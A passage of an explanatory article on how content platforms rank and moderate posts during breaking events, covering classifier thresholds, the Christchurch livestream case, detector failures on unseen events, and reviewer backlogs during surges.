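# Human oversight of ranking and moderation during breaking events on content platforms

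## How do ranking and moderation work, and what does a breaking event change?

Content platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X use two processes to handle their users' posts. Moderation applies the platform's rules to decide whether to remove a post, restrict it or leave it alone. Ranking selects and orders the posts that each user sees. Software makes most of the decisions in both processes, while people write the rules, check a small share of the posts and adjust the software when it goes wrong. A breaking event is a rare, sudden event, such as an attack, a riot or the outbreak of a war, that produces a surge of posts within minutes or hours. It strains this system in several ways at once.

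Platforms rely on software because of the volume of posts. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) cite Facebook's own figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. Machines now make most moderation decisions, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a paper from the Oversight Board, the independent body that rules on disputed Meta cases. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of 2026, and software made 94.1% of those removals without human review, as Social Media Today reported from the company's August disclosure. That percentage excludes videos that software passed and nobody reviewed.

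### The path of one video

Suppose a bystander uploads a clip of the minutes after an explosion in a city centre. Before the clip appears, software compares it with files that the platform has already banned. This technique, hash matching, turns each file into a short digital fingerprint (a hash) and looks for the same or a very similar one on a list. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to the state's attorney general, names lists of child abuse imagery that two specialist organisations compile, and describes similarity detection for other banned material. Meta keeps its own collections, called Media Matching Service banks. Software makes the match and acts on it, but the list depends on earlier choices about what to include. The Oversight Board found that Meta had added an AI-made nude image resembling an American public figure to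 a bank after seeing press reports about it. A similar image of an Indian public figure had drawn no such coverage, and Meta added it only after the Board asked.

Matching works best on copies and has trouble with small changes that alter the meaning. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) illustrates this with three pictures: a misleading health post, a screenshot of that post with a computer's menu bar across the top, and a near-identical version in which two changed words make the headline true. Loose matching removes the accurate version along with the false ones, while strict matching misses the screenshot.

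The bystander's clip is new, so it matches nothing and goes next to a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely a post is to break a given rule, such as the rule on graphic violence. TikTok's automated check covers images, audio, titles, descriptions and keywords, and the company has started to add large language models (general models that can apply a written rule without training on examples of it). The classifier only produces a score. At Meta, a separate program uses that score to delete the post, demote it, send it to a reviewer or take no action.

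The platform acts automatically on posts that score above a confidence threshold. Lykouris and Weng describe a common arrangement with two cut-offs, in which software removes posts scoring above the higher one, leaves up those below the lower one, and sends the uncertain posts in between to people. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a similar system, which may remove posts that are nearly certain to be violations and ranks the rest for human review. TikTok says that it reserves automatic removal for the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity. If its software gives an uncertain result for a new upload, a moderator reviews the video, and it goes up only if the moderator finds no violation.

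If the explosion clip passes the first check, it enters the ranking system, the software that decides which posts each user sees and in what order, based largely on how people have behaved on the platform before. No person chooses the clip for any particular viewer. Software can also demote the clip, which means showing it to fewer people without removing it. TikTok does this by making a video ineligible for the For You feed, its main stream of recommendations, and sometimes by making it harder to find in search. It may demote shocking footage and misinformation, among other material. TikTok's systems may also send videos with many views back to human moderators for a second check.

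Viewers can report the clip at any time, but a person does not always decide the outcome. Meta says, on a page updated in November 2024, that when its technology can analyse a reported post, it decides automatically whether to act. Reports have since become more important at Meta. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the company would wait for someone to report a lower-severity violation before acting on it. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) reproduces his statement.

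Posts that need a person go into a review queue, and software sets the order. Meta lists three considerations: how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. There are several ways to turn these into a ranking. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, a paper with two co-authors at Meta, describe three that platforms use:

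- put the posts most likely to break a rule at the front;
- multiply that likelihood by the views each post gained in the last period;
- multiply it by the views that a model expects each post still to gain.

Ten minutes after upload, the bystander's clip may have few views, so a review queue ordered only by recent views will leave it near the back, even if it is about to spread. A forecast of its popularity might move it up. By 2021, Facebook had a model for predicting popularity, and *QUEST* (2021), a paper on simulating its review queues, suggested using such forecasts to set priorities. These forecasts are uncertain, though, because a post's audience depends on who happens to share it and on what the ranking system does next.

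When a reviewer becomes free, software picks a queue that suits their language and skills and gives them the post at the top. This is usually an at-scale reviewer, a front-line moderator who applies written rules to many posts a day. In the Facebook system that Lykouris and Weng summarise, the reviewer can keep the post, remove it, transfer it to another queue or put it back. The decision also becomes training data, which affects how later posts are scored. Reviewers label only the posts that software sends them, so if a classifier confidently passes a type of harmful post, no reviewer corrects the mistake unless the post arrives by another route, such as a user report.

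If the platform removes the clip, the uploader can appeal, and at TikTok appeals go to human moderators. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users in the EU had appealed through internal channels under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission. This figure doesn't measure the error rate for moderation as a whole, since people appeal when they believe the platform got it wrong. Appeals also don't always correct mistakes about context. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) describes a video in which one of the British charity's fact-checkers gave advice on avoiding false claims about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok's automated systems flagged it as "violent and criminal behaviour", TikTok removed it, and the appeal failed.

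Some posts call for knowledge that a front-line reviewer lacks. Escalation means passing such a post to in-house specialists who can weigh context. People decide both whether to escalate a post and what to do with it afterward. TikTok, for instance, gives its misinformation moderators extra training, a database of claims that fact-checkers have already assessed, and direct contact with those fact-checkers. For the explosion clip, a specialist might check whether the footage is recent, whether the caption names the right city, and whether the person posting it is reporting the violence or celebrating it.

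### Precision, recall and the threshold

Two measures describe how well a classifier works. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier flags.

precision = correctly flagged posts ÷ all flagged posts

recall = correctly flagged posts ÷ all rule-breaking posts

Low precision means the system flags or removes many permitted posts, which are false positives. Low recall means it misses many harmful posts. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts break a rule. With a threshold of 0.70, the classifier flags 320 posts, of which 160 break the rule, so precision is 50% and recall is 80%. If the platform raises the threshold to 0.95, the classifier flags 110 posts, of which 100 break the rule, so precision rises to 91% and recall falls to 50%. Raising a threshold usually improves precision but can never increase recall, because it only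 takes posts off the flagged list. When Zuckerberg said in the same statement that Meta's filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content", he was accepting more missed violations in return for fewer wrongful removals.

Companies publish more about precision than about recall, the share of violating posts that their classifiers catch. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision, measured as the share of removals that were correct, above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. It also reports that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, which could still mean nearly 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion posts. The report's summary gives no recall figure. Meta does publish prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people view breaks the rules, which captures some of the harm that gets through but doesn't measure recall.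 Social Media Today quoted TikTok as claiming that checks had confirmed 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions for the second half of 2025. The reliability of that figure depends on who did the checking and how they chose the sample.

These are also averages over months. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) described the company's rate of mistakes in the last quarter of 2025 as consistent, except that false positives more than doubled for "a very brief period" because of a bug. Breaking events are also brief, so a platform can have a good quarterly figure even if it performed badly on the day an attack filled people's feeds.

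### Three kinds of human work

Terms like "human oversight" and "human in the loop" can refer to quite different jobs. One job, judging individual posts, belongs to at-scale reviewers, appeal moderators and escalation specialists. Their decisions are the most sensitive to context and affect the fewest posts, although a decision to add a file to a matching bank affects every copy of that file.

Other people set rules and thresholds. They write the policy on graphic violence, choose the score at which software removes a post automatically, and add keywords when a new slur or slogan appears. A change at this level affects thousands of posts that no reviewer will see. After an Instagram classifier removed a Brazilian breast cancer awareness post for nudity, the Oversight Board pressed Meta to improve how its software reads text inside images. Meta did so, and over 30 days in early 2023 the improvements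 helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

The remaining job is deciding what the platform promotes. Editors do this by hand when they pick stories for a news panel. Staff who choose which signals raise a post's ranking, or who write TikTok's standards for the For You feed, do it in advance for all users. Even a platform with many people reviewing posts can have nobody monitoring what its ranking system promotes to millions of people during a breaking event.

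### What changes when news breaks

During a breaking event, the volume of posts jumps while the number of trained reviewers on shift stays roughly the same. Lykouris and Weng point out that fixed thresholds make this worse, because a threshold that sends reviewers a manageable number of borderline posts on a normal day sends too many during a surge, and the queue backs up.

Labelled examples are also scarce, and in the first hour of an attack there may be none. Meta says its technology becomes accurate gradually, after learning from thousands of human decisions. Facebook said a shortage of similar training footage was one reason its systems missed the live video of the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now processes. Such a shift can lower both precision and recall even if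 nobody changes the threshold. In the invented case, suppose the event adds 100 rule-breaking clips and a batch of permitted news footage. The classifier recognises 10 of the rule-breaking clips and wrongly flags 90 of the news clips. Precision falls from 91% to 52%, and recall from 50% to 37%.

During a breaking event, the facts are unsettled. A reviewer can see that a clip shows blood but may be unable to tell whether an air strike or a gas leak caused an explosion, or whether the footage is five years old and from another country. A collection of previously checked claims helps with recycled rumours but is of little use for a claim invented twenty minutes ago.

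An attacker's supporters may post a recording as propaganda, while a journalist posts the same recording as news and a witness keeps it online as evidence of a crime. Hash matching treats the three uploads alike because the files are alike. Human reviewers can also misjudge a post's purpose. Users often tell the Oversight Board that Meta has taken down posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it, because automated systems, and sometimes reviewers, could not tell the condemnation from the hate speech.

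Finally, a post may get most of its views before anyone reviews it. TikTok reports that in 2024, over 96% of the content its automated technology removed had no views when it was removed. That figure covers only what the software caught, and the hard cases in a breaking event are the ones it lets through. The later a moderator makes the correct decision on those, the less good it does. If a clip gets 70% of its lifetime views in three hours and a reviewer reaches it in the fourth, removing it prevents at most 30% of its views. Delay also does harm when the software has wrongly held back a permitted clip, such as a witness's warning to stay away from a street. By the time a moderator releases it, the people who needed the warning may already have walked there.

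## Why do trained detectors miss events unlike those they learned from?

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook's classifiers did not flag the broadcast. The failure is unusually well documented because the company published figures the following week and a former employee later disclosed an internal review. Trained detectors are weaker in breaking events like this one because attacks are extremely rare among ordinary posts and a new one may look unlike anything in the training data.

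### The Christchurch livestream

Most of the figures come from Guy Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. Rosen, then Facebook's vice-president for product management, wrote that the live broadcast drew fewer than 200 views and no user reports. The first report arrived 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. The video had about 4,000 views by the time Facebook removed it. The company removed it within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, according to Chris Sonderby's *Update on New Zealand* (2019).

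A different rule might have brought that first report to a reviewer sooner. Facebook prioritized reports about live videos because reviewers who saw them in time could alert emergency services. It had extended this priority to broadcasts that had just ended, but only if the viewer reported a possible suicide. The first person to report the Christchurch video chose another reason, so the report did not get priority. Facebook had written the rule for emergencies it had already dealt with, much as it had trained its classifiers on footage it already had.

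Before anyone alerted Facebook to the video, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more that had already appeared. Few people saw the original on Facebook, so the main harm in missing it was probably that someone had time to save and share a copy.

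Rosen blamed a shortage of examples. He wrote that a classifier needs many thousands of them, and that Facebook had enough for nudity, terrorist propaganda and graphic violence, but attacks like this one were too rare. RNZ's *Christchurch terror attack video a type not seen before, says Facebook* reported that Neil Potts, the company's public policy director, gave British MPs a similar explanation.

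Facebook's internal review supports part of its explanation that the event was rare, though the company has an obvious interest in saying so. Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* describes the review, a June 2019 document that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The broadcast had scored relatively low on Facebook's classifier for graphic violence. By Rosen's account, the company had plenty of graphic violence to train on, so the gap was probably more specific. Facebook lacked footage of a real shooting from the attacker's point of view. Its systems could also detect a violation only after five minutes of broadcasting, a long delay when the violence starts at once.

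### Recognising a new event and matching a known one

Finding the live broadcast and blocking its copies were different tasks. To find the broadcast, a classifier had to score footage that nobody had seen or labelled. Hash matching can block copies without training examples of attacks, but only after someone has identified the first file, as the police did in Christchurch.

Facebook's figures imply that it blocked 80% of copies at upload (1.2 million out of 1.5 million), but they count only the copies that Facebook found. If another 500,000 had stayed up unnoticed, the true share would have been 60%. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* shows that some copies did stay up. A year after the attack, the group identified eight versions on Facebook, all of which appeared to date from shortly after the shootings. A search by outsiders can't establish how many others remained.

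Altered copies caused much of the difficulty. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions, and some got past its matching software, so it also began comparing soundtracks. Rosen contrasted this with official Islamic State propaganda, which mainstream broadcasters do not show and ordinary users rarely share. He also said Facebook was experimenting with sharing links to such material with other companies through an industry forum.

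Matching at this speed also depended on people at Facebook deciding to ban the video outright, including extracts in news reports and copies that users posted to raise awareness. Software could then remove every match, whatever the user's purpose. Rosen acknowledged that some people had shared the video to denounce the violence, but he didn't say how many of the 1.5 million removals were such posts. If Facebook had wanted to keep news extracts, its reviewers would have had to sort through an average of 62,500 matches an hour.

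### Rare events and false alarms

Class imbalance, where one category has far more examples than another, causes problems in both training and use. Suppose a platform carries 10 million live streams in a day, and one of them shows an attack. A program that labelled every stream harmless would be right 99.99999% of the time, so recognising the attack would barely improve its score if training rewarded only overall accuracy. Engineers can give rare examples extra weight, but with only a handful of recordings, the model may learn details specific to them, such as the street or the camera, and still miss the next attack.

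Less extreme imbalances also affect disaster research. *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events* (Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues, 2025) uses three collections of crisis tweets and notes that the most critical categories tend to have the fewest examples. In the largest, HumAID, only 1,508 of 39,476 training posts (3.8%) were requests for help or reports of urgent needs.

Once the detector is in use, rarity produces false alarms. Suppose the platform has a detector with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless stream in a thousand. For the day with a single attack:

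false alarms = 0.001 × 9,999,999 ≈ 10,000

review time at one minute each = 10,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 167 hours

precision ≈ 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.01%

A detector that sounds excellent is therefore wrong in about 9,999 of every 10,000 alarms. Reviewing those alarms would take about 21 eight-hour shifts, a manageable workload for a company with thousands of reviewers. Keeping the reviewers attentive would be harder, because each would watch nearly 500 harmless streams per shift and at most one of them would see a real attack. If attacks came once a month, reviewers would clear about 300,000 false alarms for each one. Rosen himself raised the concern that if software flagged thousands of live-streamed video games, which can resemble real shootings, reviewers might miss the stream in which someone needed help.

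The example's 95% recall is also optimistic for a new kind of event, because a platform might measure recall on familiar kinds of violence. The Christchurch video scored low, so Facebook would have needed a lower threshold to catch it. If that raised the false positive rate to 1%, reviewers would face about 100,000 false alarms and 1,667 hours of review. A reviewer would also have to reach the right stream quickly, because the Christchurch broadcast lasted only about 17 minutes.

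### How the data change from one event to the next

Rarity leaves a model with few examples to learn from, and distribution shift makes those examples less useful. *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing* (2025) describes three ways that training posts can differ from the posts a detector is later applied to. The words may change, for instance from politicians' names to medical terms, and so may the pattern of sharing and replies. The link between those features and the correct label may also change, so that a phrase that used to accompany true reports now accompanies false ones.

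A detector can make confident mistakes when a feature it learned to associate with a label no longer goes with that label. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, found an example in Twitter15, a standard collection of rumours. Its largest event, the death of the actor Paul Walker, has 80 posts, all labelled "true", and 78 of them contain his name. A classifier trained on them can score well by treating the words "Paul Walker" as a sign of truth, although the name doesn't indicate whether a later post about him is accurate. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Seeberger and colleagues describe the same risk with hashtags such as #JakartaFlood, which identify one disaster. A classifier may learn to associate such a hashtag with whatever kind of information people were posting about that disaster.

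The mix of categories changes too. In HumAID, posts with no humanitarian content made up 4.8% of the training data and 10.1% of the posts from later disasters that the researchers held back for testing. A change like this can lower a detector's score even if it is just as good at telling the categories apart. Many studies report F1, a single figure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

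A detector that catches 80% of false posts and wrongly flags 10% of true ones has a precision of 89% and an F1 of 0.84 if half of all posts are false. If only 5% are false, its precision drops to 30% and its F1 to 0.43, even though it separates true posts from false ones just as well.

To separate these effects, *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news corpus, reports four measures whenever the test data differ from the training data:

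- F1 at the original threshold, which is what a deployed system would achieve;
- the best F1 that any threshold could have produced from the same scores;
- average precision, which measures how well the scores put false items ahead of true ones;
- F1 after resampling the test data to restore the original proportion of false items.

If a detector's scores still rank harmful posts above harmless ones but the threshold no longer fits, a crisis team can recover much of the lost performance by moving the threshold. If the scores no longer separate the two, no threshold will help, and the platform needs a different model or more people. To find out which problem the platform has, someone must label a sample of posts from the new event.

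### Tests that hold back whole events

To test a classifier, researchers train it on some labelled posts and measure how well it handles the rest. Many studies choose the test posts at random. *Truth over Tricks* (2025), a study of shortcut learning in misinformation detectors, notes that this gives the training and test sets similar distributions. Posts about the same event then appear in both, and a model that has learned an actor's name can score well by relying on it again. A stricter test keeps every post about certain events out of training and uses those posts to test the model.

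Wu and Hooi tested eight published models on both versions, averaging 20 runs for each. They used Twitter15 (1,490 posts about 298 events), the similar Twitter16 (818 posts about 182 events) and a sample of 973 posts about nine events from PHEME, a collection of conversations about newsworthy events. On Twitter16, the best accuracy fell from 90.2% when the training and test posts shared events to 44.3% when they didn't. Guessing among the four roughly equal categories would score about 25%, so the models had learned something that carried over to new events, but much less than their accuracy on shared events suggested.

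That fall is partly due to an inflated starting score. Twitter15 and Twitter16 contain many near-identical posts, including exact duplicates, so a random split can put one copy in the training set and another in the test set. In both datasets, every post about an event also has the same label. In PHEME, where annotators labelled posts one by one, the best result fell from 69.2% to 43.4%. The Twitter16 test was also small, with roughly 184 posts per run.

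Tests that split posts by date showed a similar weakness. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, re-tested models on four rumour collections and found that random splits overestimated performance on all of them. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) reports that the accuracy of one leading model on Twitter15 was at least 39.4% lower with splits by date. Results also fell when the researchers trained models on later posts and tested them on earlier ones. This suggests that the models depended on test posts closely resembling the training posts, and that age alone did not explain the drop.

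More recently, Zeng, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent*, tested detectors on a genuinely new event, the COVID-19 pandemic. They trained three detectors designed to catch rumours early on PHEME or another Twitter collection, both from before the pandemic. They then compared how well these detectors and the same detectors trained on pandemic data identified pandemic rumours. Each training set had only 50 labelled examples, which reasonably imitates the first hours of an event but is far fewer than a large platform has overall. The score was macro F1, the equally weighted average of the F1 scores for the two categories.

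Training on PHEME lowered one detector's score from 0.528 to 0.316, a fall of 40%. (The paper gives 67.8% because it divides by the lower score.) The other two fell from 0.524 to 0.394 and from 0.530 to 0.341. Training on the other Twitter collection lowered scores by only 0.04 to 0.06, less than the standard deviation between runs on pandemic data. The choice of past events therefore seems to matter. PHEME covers few events, which may make it easier for a model to learn details specific to them, but the experiment did not test that explanation. Even with pandemic examples, scores of about 0.53 are poor for a choice between two categories.

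Wei, Luo and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,487 news items from June 2024 to September 2025 for *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity*. Six detectors that use only an item's content scored between 83.8% and 89.5% on GossipCop, an English-language collection from 2017, but between 49.4% and 57.1% on the recent items. Always answering "real" would have scored 56.3% on the recent items, better than five of the six detectors. It would have scored about 80% on GossipCop, which makes the detectors' results there less impressive too.

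However, the recent set differs in how its fake items were made as well as in its date. A language model produced them by altering genuine articles, for example by changing names, places and dates. The drop therefore reflects both unfamiliar events and an unfamiliar method of faking, so it probably overstates the effect of new events alone.

*T3SVFND* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller loss for video. It used 3,654 Chinese short videos, half of them fake, about 738 events, and compared a split by date with a split by event, in which no event appeared in both the training and test sets. Accuracy was between 0.7 and 6.1 points lower with the split by event. The split by date was already a fairly hard test, and the study has no result for a random split, so these losses are not comparable with the 46-point fall on Twitter16.

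| Test | Material | Score in the easier or familiar setting | Score in the unfamiliar setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hooi, Twitter16 | 818 posts, 182 events | Accuracy 72.7–90.2% with shared events | 28.8–44.3% with separate events |
| Wu and Hooi, PHEME | 973 posts, 9 events | Accuracy 58.3–69.2% with shared events | 37.3–43.4% with separate events |
| Zeng and colleagues, three earlier detectors | 50 labelled training examples | Macro F1 0.524–0.530, trained on pandemic data | 0.316–0.394, trained on PHEME |
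| Wei and colleagues, six content-only detectors | 3,487 recent news items | Accuracy 83.8–89.5% on GossipCop | 49.4–57.1% on recent items |
| Zhang and colleagues, six trained detectors | 3,654 videos, 738 events | Accuracy 74.0–84.5%, split by date | 68.9–80.9%, split by event |

All these experiments found that detectors perform worse on unfamiliar events, but they don't provide a single rate of loss that a platform could apply to its own classifiers. They used research models and public datasets, most of which contain far more false items than a normal feed. They also mostly test whether a claim is true, while the Christchurch classifier had to recognise violence. Some new systems still haven't been tested across events. *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization* (2026) warns that models trained on a pool of past disasters may learn features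 of those particular events, and acknowledges that it did not test its own model this way.

### Retraining with substitute footage

After the Christchurch attack, Facebook tried to make up for the missing training examples by gathering police and body-camera footage, military videos, and recordings of recreational and simulated shootings, partly through its links with law enforcement. According to Gizmodo's account of the internal review, retraining on this material and improving another detection tool cut the time needed to flag a live-streamed shooting from five minutes to about 12 seconds.

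That is a large improvement for the type of footage Facebook had in mind. But the company made the measurement itself, within about three months of the attack, and Gizmodo reports no false positive rate, so we can't tell how many video-game streams or visits to a shooting range the new detector would have sent to reviewers. We also can't tell from its speed on substitute recordings how it would perform in the next attack, when the camera, setting and lighting may all be different.

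Facebook's systems continued to miss violent broadcasts. Gizmodo lists the 2020 shooting of David Dorn, a retired police chief, and a man's live video of his girlfriend's shooting a few months later. In August 2021 a far-right extremist broadcast a bomb threat for hours. A bomb threat would have contained little that a detector for first-person shootings could recognise. Substitute footage can prepare a system only for kinds of events that staff have already thought of.

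Some of Facebook's other changes did not depend on recognising the footage. Viewers could report violence or terrorism on a live stream with one click, and an internal "terrorism" tag helped staff track those reports. Facebook also barred people who posted especially serious material from broadcasting for 30 days. Before the attack, an account it had internally flagged as a possible terrorist's could still go live. These measures can help with an unfamiliar attack, but reporting depends on viewers, and none reported the Christchurch video while it was live.

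Researchers have tried to make training less dependent on past events. Seeberger and colleagues hid half of the names, hashtags and numbers in the training posts, so that the model had to rely more on the surrounding words. They also trained a small companion model on those details alone, to absorb the shortcuts, and discarded it before testing. The full method, which also uses separate components for each type of disaster, raised macro F1 on unseen events by 2.1 to 4.4 points over a standard model. But it assumes the operator already knows the type of event. That is reasonable for a hurricane, but in the first minutes after an explosion nobody may know whether it was an accident or an attack.

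Zhang and colleagues instead adapted their model to the new event without labels. They hid words in the text of the new videos and trained the model to predict the missing words from the pictures and sound. This raised accuracy on unseen events from 77.6% to 80.9%. Reviewers do not have to label examples, but the platform must first collect enough videos of the event, and some may have spread widely by then.

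Large language models avoid some of this dependence on old footage, but they can make other mistakes. Wu and Hooi looked instead at who was posting. Their method combined the text of a post with the writing style of the publisher's other posts, and it improved accuracy on unseen events by an average of 14.18% over the best competing models. It works because established accounts tend to be consistently reliable or unreliable, so it can't draw on such a record when a witness opens an account to post a first video.

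## How much can human reviewers handle when volume jumps?

When classifiers can't recognise a new kind of event, people have to do more of the work, and a platform can't recruit and train more reviewers in an afternoon. Review queues also empty much more slowly than they fill, so a six-hour surge can leave a backlog that takes days to clear.

### Reviewer numbers in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish figures on their moderators and, since the second half of 2025, to use a common template. TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). That was 64 more than six months earlier, but 41% fewer than the 6,354 reported for the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). Meta's EU moderation staff fell by 23% between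 its last two reports, from about 7,700 to about 5,900, according to Social Media Today.

TikTok now has fewer moderators for more users in the EU. It had 135.9 million monthly users there in October 2023, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. In the last quarter of that year it had 6,287 moderators, or one for every 21,600 users. By the first half of 2026 it had 189 million users and one moderator for every 50,600. Software may now do work that people did before, so moderation may not have got worse, but the company has fewer people to call on when the software fails.

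These totals cover all staff, including those who are off duty when a surge begins. Someone who works 40 hours a week is on duty for 24% of the week's 168 hours. If all 3,738 of TikTok's moderators worked full time, about 890 would be on duty at any moment, before allowing for holidays, breaks and sickness.

Those 890 would also have to cover many languages. Kroet reported that in early 2024 TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish, and that it had cut its English, French and German teams while adding staff not assigned to any language. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares six companies using their EU disclosures and separate estimates of how much content is in each language. It finds that the smaller platforms left millions of EU users without any moderator for their national language. Across the platforms, Spanish, Portuguese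 and Arabic had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English. Reviewers need to know the language to judge a rumour about who wounded someone, though they may be able to judge a picture of the wounded person without understanding the caption.

Counts of decisions don't show how much people can review either. TikTok removed about 112 million uploads in the second half of 2025 and 104 million in the next six months. If people took part in the 5.9% of the later removals that were not fully automated, they handled about 6.1 million, or nine a day for each moderator. Moderators presumably do far more, because the count omits every video they watched and left up. Meta's data add another complication. In its EU report on Facebook for the first half of 2025, the company acknowledges that it could not always separate Facebook's data from those of its other services (Meta, 2025).

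### A six-hour surge

A hypothetical example shows how quickly a review queue can grow. A platform has 1,000 reviewers on duty at all hours, and each decides 60 posts an hour, for a total of 60,000. On a normal day they receive 50,000 posts an hour and keep up comfortably. Such volumes are plausible for a large platform. Meta counted hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Sending reviewers one in every thousand of 200 billion pieces over a quarter would produce about 90,000 reviews an hour.

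Now an attack raises arrivals to 150,000 an hour for six hours:

growth of the backlog = 150,000 − 60,000 = 90,000 posts an hour

backlog after six hours = 6 × 90,000 = 540,000 posts

time to clear it = 540,000 ÷ (60,000 − 50,000) = 54 hours

The backlog takes nine times as long to clear as it took to build, because ordinary posts keep arriving after the surge and leave reviewers only 10,000 posts an hour of spare capacity. If reviewers work in order of arrival, the last post of the surge waits nine hours. A post that arrives a day after that waits five hours, even if it is unrelated to the attack.

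The result depends heavily on that spare capacity. If the same staff normally received 57,000 posts an hour, clearing the backlog would take 180 hours. If unfamiliar posts slowed each reviewer from 60 decisions an hour to 50, the backlog would reach 600,000 posts and stay there, because ordinary arrivals would take up all the reviewers' time. Bringing in 200 more reviewers after the surge would cut the clearing time from 54 hours to about 25.

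A shortage of reviewers who read a particular language can create a backlog even when the platform has enough reviewers overall. Say 50 of the 1,000 reviewers read the language of the country where the attack happened, and they normally receive 2,500 posts an hour. The attack adds 10,000 posts an hour in that language for six hours. Total arrivals rise to 60,000 an hour, which the full staff could just handle, but those 50 reviewers can clear only 3,000 of the 12,500 posts they now receive each hour. Their backlog reaches 57,000 posts and then takes 114 hours, nearly five days, to clear. Machine translation would let other reviewers help, though it may lose the slang or local reference that makes a post a threat.

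### Which posts go first

In the larger surge, reviewers can see only 40% of incoming posts, so the order of the review queue determines which harm they prevent. The table shows four invented posts waiting for one reviewer. Severity is the harm of one view, on a scale the platform chose. Expected harm is severity times the likelihood of a violation times the number of views still to come.

| Post | Severity | Likelihood of violation | Expected further views | Expected harm |
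|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to attack a named building | 10 | 30% | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Graphic clip without a warning | 3 | 95% | 2,000 | 5,700 |
| Claim naming an innocent man as the attacker | 4 | 40% | 50,000 | 80,000 |
| Spam using the event's hashtag | 1 | 90% | 30,000 | 27,000 |

A queue ordered by severity puts the call to violence first. One ordered by likelihood puts the graphic clip first, and one ordered by likelihood times expected views puts the spam first. Only multiplying severity, likelihood and expected views puts the false accusation first. That rule does best here partly because the table measures harm in the same way. The severity scale is also a human judgment. If the platform rated the call to violence at 100 instead of 10, its expected harm would rise to 150,000 and it would go first.

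A bad forecast can keep a post from ever reaching a reviewer. If the false accusation comes from a new account with few followers, the software may predict 500 further views instead of 50,000. The post's score then falls from 80,000 to 800, the lowest of the four, and reviewers never get that far down the list during the surge. The platform can recalculate the score as views come in, but some of the harm will already have happened. An error in the likelihood does similar damage. The platform could guard against these errors by reserving a small part of reviewers' time for posts near the bottom of the list. In this example, 1% of capacity would allow 600 such checks an hour.

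Ordering by likelihood also sends reviewers to the posts where they help least. If the platform removes every clip that is 95% likely to break a rule, it will be wrong about 5% of the time. With posts like the accusation, it will be wrong about 40% of the time if it leaves them all up and 60% if it removes them all, so a reviewer who can settle the question prevents more mistakes there.

### What a late review can still prevent

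The value of removing a post depends on how many people have yet to see it. At least 95% of the original Christchurch video's views on Facebook came after the live broadcast ended and before Facebook removed the video, so a faster response could have prevented many of them even though the attack was over.

A simple way to describe the loss is to give each post a half-life, the time in which it gets half of its remaining views. If that time stays constant:

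share of views still preventable = 2^(−delay ÷ half-life)

| Delay before review | Half-life of 2 hours | Half-life of 6 hours | Half-life of 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | 89% | 97% |
| 3 hours | 35% | 71% | 92% |
| 9 hours | 4% | 35% | 77% |

These percentages are calculated, not measured, and real posts are less regular. A post may get almost no views for a day until a celebrity shares it. But the percentages show why the nine-hour wait in the example would matter much more for a post that people see in a fast-moving feed than for one they find through search a week later. They also apply to restoring a permitted post that software has hidden by mistake.

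The half-life also affects the order in which reviewers should work. At the end of the six-hour surge, reviewers working in order of arrival would be opening posts that were 3.6 hours old. With a half-life of two hours, a correct removal would prevent only 29% of a post's views. If reviewers took the newest posts first, they would review the same number and prevent nearly all the views on each harmful one, but older posts that were still spreading would go unreviewed.

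Late reviews can be more useful than this arithmetic suggests, because once a reviewer bans a new video, hash matching can block later copies of it.

### When a post is worth a reviewer's time

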